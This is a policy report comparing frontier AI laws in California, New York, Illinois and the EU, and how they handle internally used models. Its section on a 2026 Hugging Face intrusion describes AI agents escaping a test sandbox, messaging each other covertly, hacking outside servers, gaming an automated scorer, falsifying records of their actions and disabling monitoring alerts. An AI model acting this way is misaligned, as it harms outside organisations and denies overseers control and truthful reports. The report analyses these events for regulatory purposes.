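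On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's rules. The document described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic had separated its legal document from its voluntary policy before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the legal document as much thinner than the voluntary policy. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so this is a critic's description. But if breaking a published promise can lead to a fine, a company has reason to put its more demanding promises in a different document.

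A similar dispute arose in July, after an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during a test. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet OpenAI's own definition of "critical" cyber capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

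### What the Legislature removed, and what other states added

Earlier versions of the bill would have given officials and the public more information about developers. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

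The earlier bill would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for internally used models. The final act instead requires them to send confidential summaries to Cal OES, which was the most important change for internal models. This reduced the risk of revealing security weaknesses, but it also meant that only one state agency is guaranteed to see the summaries.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed a good deal from SB 53, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 closely aligned the two. Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that all three laws use the threshold of 10^26 operations.

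| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, with an amendment in March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force in early December 2026? | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, takes effect 1 January 2027 | No, takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
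| Main addition to California's approach | Not applicable | Registration of large developers | Annual independent audit |

New York's register of large developers fills a gap in California's system. Kwon and Casper explain that a large developer must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The register will show officials which companies to watch, but not which internal models those companies have. The law also requires quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use but, as in California, not the underlying data. It covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a company might be able to keep an internal model exempt by running it elsewhere.

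Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly audit, in which an independent third party checks whether a developer has complied with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Someone outside the company will then have a reason to compare its promises with its conduct, which might have helped to resolve the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the audit duty starts only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and an annual audit is far too slow to reveal a jump in capabilities that happened last month.

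Illinois's shorter deadline for reporting incidents is a clearer improvement. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* reported a 72-hour limit when the bill passed, which matches New York's and is 12 days shorter than California's. This will help after an accident, but it won't speed up reports of a capability that has not yet caused one.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace is a good reason not to write fixed test scores into a statute, since the scores could be obsolete within a year, but it is a weaker reason not to require a company to tell the state promptly when one of its models passes a threshold the company has set. None of the duties described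 here includes such a notice.

The federal government may also override all three laws. Gallagher reports that on 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

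## Does the EU AI Act reach models that are used only inside a company?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, probably covers some models that a company uses only internally. But this isn't explicit in the text, and lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. The law is clearest about models that a company plans to release in Europe. The company must tell the European Commission about these early, sometimes before training begins. If a company plans to use a model only internally, whether the law applies depends on where staff use it and what they use it for.

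### A notice that can arrive before the model exists

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also place a model in the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

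The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold. If the company learns earlier that the model will pass it, the two weeks start then. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that companies plan large training runs and reserve chips in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main run starts, and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold.

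Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model using far more than 10^25 operations. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If training runs from April to June, staff start using the model in August and customers get it in October, the Commission will have known about the model for about five months before its first internal use. The compute notice gives earlier warning than any other duty described so far.

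The notice contains very little, though. The Commission asks for an estimate of the amount of computation, to two significant figures, and how the company calculated it. Officials learn from this that a large model exists or soon will, but not what it can do. A company needs to describe the model's abilities only if it wants to argue that the model does not belong in the top category, in which case it should supply actual or forecast test scores.

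Frontier labs can expect all their new flagship models to pass 10^25 operations, so a notice does not distinguish a capability jump from a routine upgrade. The guidelines also treat everything a company does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, so the company would not have to send a second compute notice if months of further training made the model much better at hacking. A compute notice for OpenAI's mathematics model would have contained nothing about the "step change" that the company noticed in the model's performance.

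The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the notification duty as covering models that companies intend to place on the EU market, so a company with no such plan could argue that it has nothing to notify.

### The Code of Practice

Companies provide fuller information later, mostly under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

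Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the Code's original signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it has not accepted the Code's more specific promises and deadlines.

Signatories must give two main documents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, which describes at a high level how the company assesses and manages systemic risks. As under SB 53, the company defines its own risk levels and decides which risks are acceptable.

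The second is a Model Report, which describes one model's capabilities and gives detailed test results. The company must also describe how it has used the model, including to develop or test other models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that the company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. An official who read this carefully might learn that an unreleased model was already helping to build the next one. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so companies should also be testing for it.

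The Model Report would be by far the best European document for spotting a capability jump, but companies have to provide it only when they place a model on the market. After that, they must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe their earlier safety case no longer holds because the model's capabilities have changed materially, for example through new tools or more computation while running. The gradual changes that Kwon and Casper describe might never meet that condition.

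Companies must also report serious incidents, the Act's term for certain harmful events involving a model. The Act requires them to do so "without undue delay", and the Code gives signatories fixed deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
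| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Under the Commission's guidelines, a cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident if it concerns the model or its physical infrastructure, even if nobody is injured. This includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. A company could therefore have to report the theft of an unreleased model to the AI Office within five days, whereas California would not treat the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone was hurt. But a new capability is not a serious incident in Europe or a critical safety incident in California.

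### The case for covering internal use

These duties are of little use for models kept inside a company if the Act does not apply to them. Whether it does is disputed, and the dispute begins with the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained network, while a system, such as a coding assistant, also includes the software, tools and permissions that let people use the model. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.

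"Placing on the market" means supplying something for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market, in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. "Putting into service" is broader because, under Article 3(11), it includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. If a company gives staff in its Dublin office a coding assistant that outsiders cannot get, it has arguably put a system into service.

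Pistillo relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, to argue that the Act covers the model inside a system as well as the system itself. Under that recital, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Staff rarely use a model on its own, since it needs tools and access to the company's files to be useful. On this argument, most internal use in the EU would bring the model under the Act. Kwon and Casper make the same argument.

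Recital 97 makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence, as printed in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), takes this to mean that the exception does not apply to those models. This strongly supports coverage, because every model that matters here is likely to be classed as having systemic risk.

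The alternative would also be odd because, as Pistillo points out, the Act would then apply to weaker, specialised AI that a company uses internally but not to its most powerful general-purpose models.

### The case against

Opponents of this reading can point to the wording of the articles. The lawmakers used "putting into service" for systems but not for general-purpose models, and Pistillo concedes that the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" does not readily suggest internal use. Under EU case law, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

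The biggest obstacle to coverage is probably Article 3(63), which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from its definition of general-purpose models. An unreleased model that runs experiments for its successor seems to fit this description well. A model outside that definition cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk either, so the word "always" in the recital does not bring it under the systemic-risk obligations.

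Those who argue that the Act covers internal models can reply that Recital 97 describes the same exclusion more narrowly, as applying to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that also drafts contracts, answers staff questions and maintains the company's website has other purposes. But this reply again relies on using a recital to narrow an article.

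The Act has two further exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo argues that this exemption covers only the period before any deployment, including internal deployment, and so ends when staff start using the system for real work. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A small model built to study how neural networks represent information would qualify.

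It is less clear whether a model that helps build commercial AI products also counts as scientific. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research, and Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law to distinguish the two. That law counts work as scientific only if it is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the AI Act would exempt a laboratory-scale experiment but not the use of a frontier model to improve the company's next product.

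Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as at the Large Hadron Collider, and scientific research is a broad category in EU data protection law that includes privately funded work and technological development. A method discovered in basic research may also be used in the next commercial model.

The case for coverage is stronger when staff in the EU use a powerful model for everyday work, because this is hard to describe as research alone. It is much weaker when a company is still testing the model or using it only in experiments. New capabilities are likely to appear first at that stage, so even if the courts accepted Pistillo's interpretation, the duties might begin only some time after the company had discovered them.

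Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive only the general framework for internal models, because Model Reports are due when a model is placed on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their view that most internal use counts as placing on the market, since the Model Report should then be due when internal use begins. If staff in an EU office had been among the first users of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, a report would have been due six weeks before Anthropic announced the model.

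The Commission has not settled this question. Its 2025 guidelines give one example of internal use that counts as placing a model on the market: using it in processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes the code for a public chatbot might qualify. *EU Commission* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission had promised to explain how the duties apply during development but that the guidelines barely do so. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

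### Models that never leave the United States

A company could avoid much of this argument by keeping its model out of Europe. The definition in Article 3(11) covers own use "in the Union", and the definition of placing on the market refers to the EU market. Neither seems to apply if an American company trains a model in Texas and only staff in California use it.

The Act might still reach a model used only inside a company through Article 2(1)(c), which covers companies outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that uses an internal system abroad to automate research and then sends the results to its European staff. But this clause concerns systems, so a regulator would still have to show that it also triggers the duties on general-purpose models. The company could also avoid the clause by no longer sending the results to Europe.

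If the company plans to release the model in Europe later, however, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. This applies wherever the model is trained.

| Situation | Does the Act apply to the model? |
|---|---|
| Staff use the model internally and the company plans an EU release | Yes, but the Model Report may not be due until release |
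| Staff in the EU use it for everyday work and no release is planned | Probably, but this is untested |
| Staff use it only in the United States and send its output to colleagues in the EU | Arguable |
| Staff use it only in the United States and nothing reaches the EU | Probably not |
| The company built it solely for scientific experiments | No |

For most commercial models, wanting to sell in Europe should be enough to bring the company under the Act. The Act's coverage is weakest for a model that a company keeps to itself because it is too dangerous to sell or too useful for AI research to share.

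### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, including a model's withdrawal from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

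Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has received is insufficient, or when its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. The Office can ask for access to the model and its source code. Refusing access can itself lead to enforcement, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). California has no comparable power to inspect a model.

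TechStory reports that a provisional EU agreement on 7 May 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed several of the Act's deadlines for high-risk uses of AI to late 2027 and 2028 but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

In principle, the AI Office can use the compute notice to decide which models to ask about. It could see that a company is training a very large model, wait until the first tests are likely to be finished, and demand the results before release. The guidelines encourage informal cooperation during training and allow for requests for access throughout a model's life. There is no public evidence so far that the AI Office has used a notice this way.

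### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office's first known requests followed public incidents. Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of outside organisations. On 31 July, two days before the new powers took effect, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes an official as saying that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. If so, the Commission heard before the public did, but only after the incidents had happened.

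By 26 August the Commission had taken its first regulatory step under the Act, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). It did not name the companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

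In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that one of the questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question bears directly on internal use. Citing Euronews, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says that the two companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

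The same reports say that some lawyers doubt the Act applies, because the models were being tested and the research exemption may cover them. This is a practical example of the dispute over Articles 2(6) and 2(8). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the cases the first enforcement test for the rules. Neither the companies' answers nor any formal findings about either company have become public.

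European officials waited months for access to at least one of the year's strongest models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos technology for months before the two sides reached an agreement in June. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Claude Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after selected partners got it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

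Partner companies had been using the model all summer, so this was not pre-release access in any useful sense. The access also went to ENISA, which supports the Commission on cybersecurity but does not enforce the Act. No public evidence shows that the AI Office itself tested Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra or OpenAI's mathematics model before outsiders could use them. Most of the negotiation over Mythos took place before August, while the Commission could request access but not require it. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament access would become mandatory "where necessary" once the new powers applied.

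Even with access, the AI Office would still depend on the companies' own standards. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers still decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as choices. A company that stopped testing too early could hand over every result it had, and the AI Office might still not learn what the model could do.

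## Why was the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion not reportable in California?

The break-ins that led to the AI Office's first information requests also raised the question of whether California's law required a report. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Cal OES, the state agency that receives reports under SB 53, said the event fell below the reporting threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion, so three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly did not apply. The fourth, deception by a model, is much harder to rule out.

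### The intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. To measure the most its models could do, it had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI tested two models as agents, meaning they worked through long tasks on their own with software tools. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other was a research model that a small number of OpenAI staff used internally and the company never planned to release.

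OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents all installed software from the same internal service, where they found a way to leave each other messages. They also exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. Agents stuck on their tasks guessed that Hugging Face might have material about the test and broke in using exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

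### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble about eight weeks before the company worked out what its agents were doing. Most of the dates below come from the technical report and its shorter companion, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, agents start leaving each other messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
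| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to agents taking ExploitGym | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the software service | OpenAI's security team |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | Law enforcement and the public, but not who was responsible |
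| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |
| 10 August | California legislators hold a hearing | |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | |

The people who could have stopped the tests lacked information that others in the company had. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board and did not understand what the communication between agents meant. They removed the agents' access, fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later. Most of the delay therefore came from the time it took to recognize what was happening, which a shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced.

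Officials first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. The company had already reported it to law enforcement when it disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The spokesperson's reported remarks do not include dates or agency names. An EU official has said that the European Commission learned of the attack before the public did.

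The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and learned who was responsible because OpenAI chose to say so. Luck also played a part, because the alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own network, an activity that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, or had targeted a company with weaker monitoring, the connection might have taken much longer to find.

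### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model.

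Many of these agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the test requires. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models had wanted to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

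The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check the records of their actions, and some worked on falsifying those records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents succeeded at least once in making the record show one action while they carried out another. The investigators found only small trials, but they could not rule out other falsifications that were better hidden.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, so the report could not establish whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests sooner, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

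OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say this did not affect anything important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse much of it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions. A state inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

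### Applying SB 53

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents for several days, but the agents did not physically hurt anyone.

The intrusion was far too small to meet the act's casualty or damage thresholds for a catastrophic risk that had materialised. It was otherwise the right type of event, because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

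Deception can be reportable even if it injures no one, but only if the model uses it to try to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, and the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The act excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit" it.

The case for reporting begins with that exclusion. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure hacking ability, and the test did not call for models to deceive OpenAI. KQED describes a different kind of test, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to leave their isolated system. They forged administrator credentials for an OpenAI service and falsified OpenAI's records of their actions. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now work around technical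 controls. That description makes it harder to argue that the episode revealed no increased risk.

KQED interprets the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A company that removes a model's safeguards and tells it to hack can expect some attempts to get around controls, and a law that treated every such attempt as an incident might discourage testing. Small trials of falsified records, made to improve a test result, also may not show a materially higher risk of mass casualties. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents that discussed falsifying records were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They did not try to hide their written reasoning, where investigators later found their plans.

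The broad interpretation of the exclusion seems the weaker argument, because the act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. The condition about catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle, because it requires a judgement that the developer makes first. A cautious developer could have reported the intrusion as deception, but there was also a defensible reason not to report it.

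Cal OES took the narrower view of the duty. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the agency's Homeland Security Division, told an Assembly committee hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The agency later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. In the reported remarks, neither Snow nor the agency said which condition the hack failed to meet. Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence about falsified records, which is the best public evidence of deception.

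At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies have had no reportable incidents or have failed to report them. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must publish aggregated figures, which may at least show whether any company has filed a report.

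State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits of companies' safety practices. These audits might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, but they would have been less likely to catch a problem that developed between May and July.

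### The same facts in New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its amended text closely follows California's, so a company could probably make the same arguments about deception under the New York law. The benefit of New York's shorter deadline would depend on when the company discovers the incident. The table treats each event as reportable, although this is doubtful for the earlier ones. It also includes the EU's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

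| If discovery was on | New York, 72 hours | EU, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. If OpenAI had recognised the 27 June alert as a reportable incident, its reports to New York and the EU would have been due before the attack, and its report to California during it. If the deadlines had run from 20 July instead, every report would have been due after OpenAI had told the public.

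The EU's definition of a serious incident covers cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody, but only if they concern the model or its physical infrastructure, and Hugging Face's servers were neither. The agents' takeover of a research cluster at OpenAI on 19 July comes closer to the definition, even though the attack on Hugging Face did more harm to outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face might instead count as serious harm to property, which has a 15-day reporting deadline.

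OpenAI could also argue that the EU AI Act did not apply because it was only testing the models. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the research model, which OpenAI never meant to sell. OpenAI's clearest legal duty may therefore concern GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved and did less of the damage.

### Other incidents and the lawsuit

According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover several other AI incidents either. The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German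 website in May, which the company had not previously disclosed.

On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then subpoenaed the company for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

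California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state wants a court to order changes to the company's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant.

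Bonta says OpenAI admitted in the investigation to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company refused to give details of every incident and answered subpoenas with published material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If Bonta's account is right, even subpoenas gave the state little more than a count of the incidents.

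A later disclosure fits SB 53's deception category better than the Hugging Face attack does. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta notes in the suit that OpenAI had found agents in internal use that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were in internal use, OpenAI would find it much harder to invoke the exclusion for evaluations. It would still have had to decide whether the agents had deceived anyone and how much their behaviour increased catastrophic risk.

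### Would a report have shown how capable the model was?

Even if OpenAI had filed a report, California might have learned very little about the unreleased model, because SB 53 does not require incident reports to include test scores or a comparison with models already on sale.

OpenAI's public statements went further, but its description of the model changed. On 21 July it called the model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol and described it as pre-release. A week later it said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. By 26 August it was describing the model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. These descriptions are compatible, since models of similar size can differ a lot in ability, but someone who read only the last one could easily miss that OpenAI had called the model more capable. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model, and OpenAI removed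 some details of the model's training and use from their report.

The attack was evidence of what the model could do, but it is hard to interpret. Hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries and used a great deal of computation. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. An official could see that the group was dangerous without knowing how much of the danger came from a more capable model and how much from the number of agents.

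The technical report did contain a clue about OpenAI's next release. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model had regained administrator access to the company's internal software service. OpenAI said the model was from the same family as Astra but had different post-training. Officials who read this on 26 August learned about a new generation of models 38 days after the event and eight days before GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

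## What access do the US and UK governments get before a model is released?

US and UK officials can study some new models before release, but only when developers agree, because neither country has a law requiring companies to provide unreleased models for testing. These voluntary arrangements gave officials early access to several of the strongest models of 2026. They work best for models that a company is about to release and worst for models it keeps internal.

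### The agreements with CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, signed the first American access agreements in August 2024, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum of understanding provided for access to the company's "major new models" before and after public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

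The Trump administration kept the arrangement and turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

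NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before public release and continue to assess them afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. The agreements support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information about weapons or computer networks. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

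By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. This is the best public evidence that the agreements give officials real access. But the figure is a count of evaluations rather than models, and it includes work done after release, so we can't tell from it how many models CAISI saw before release, or how long before.

On 11 May, Rozen reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, and that the link later redirected to CAISI's home page. The text is still available in an email bulletin from NIST.

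*US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the government did not disclose the details of the agreements. Several of the missing details matter for early warning. Outsiders don't know whether a company must provide a model at all, or how many days before release it must do so. They also don't know which models count as major, or whether the agreements cover a model that a company uses internally and doesn't plan to sell. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

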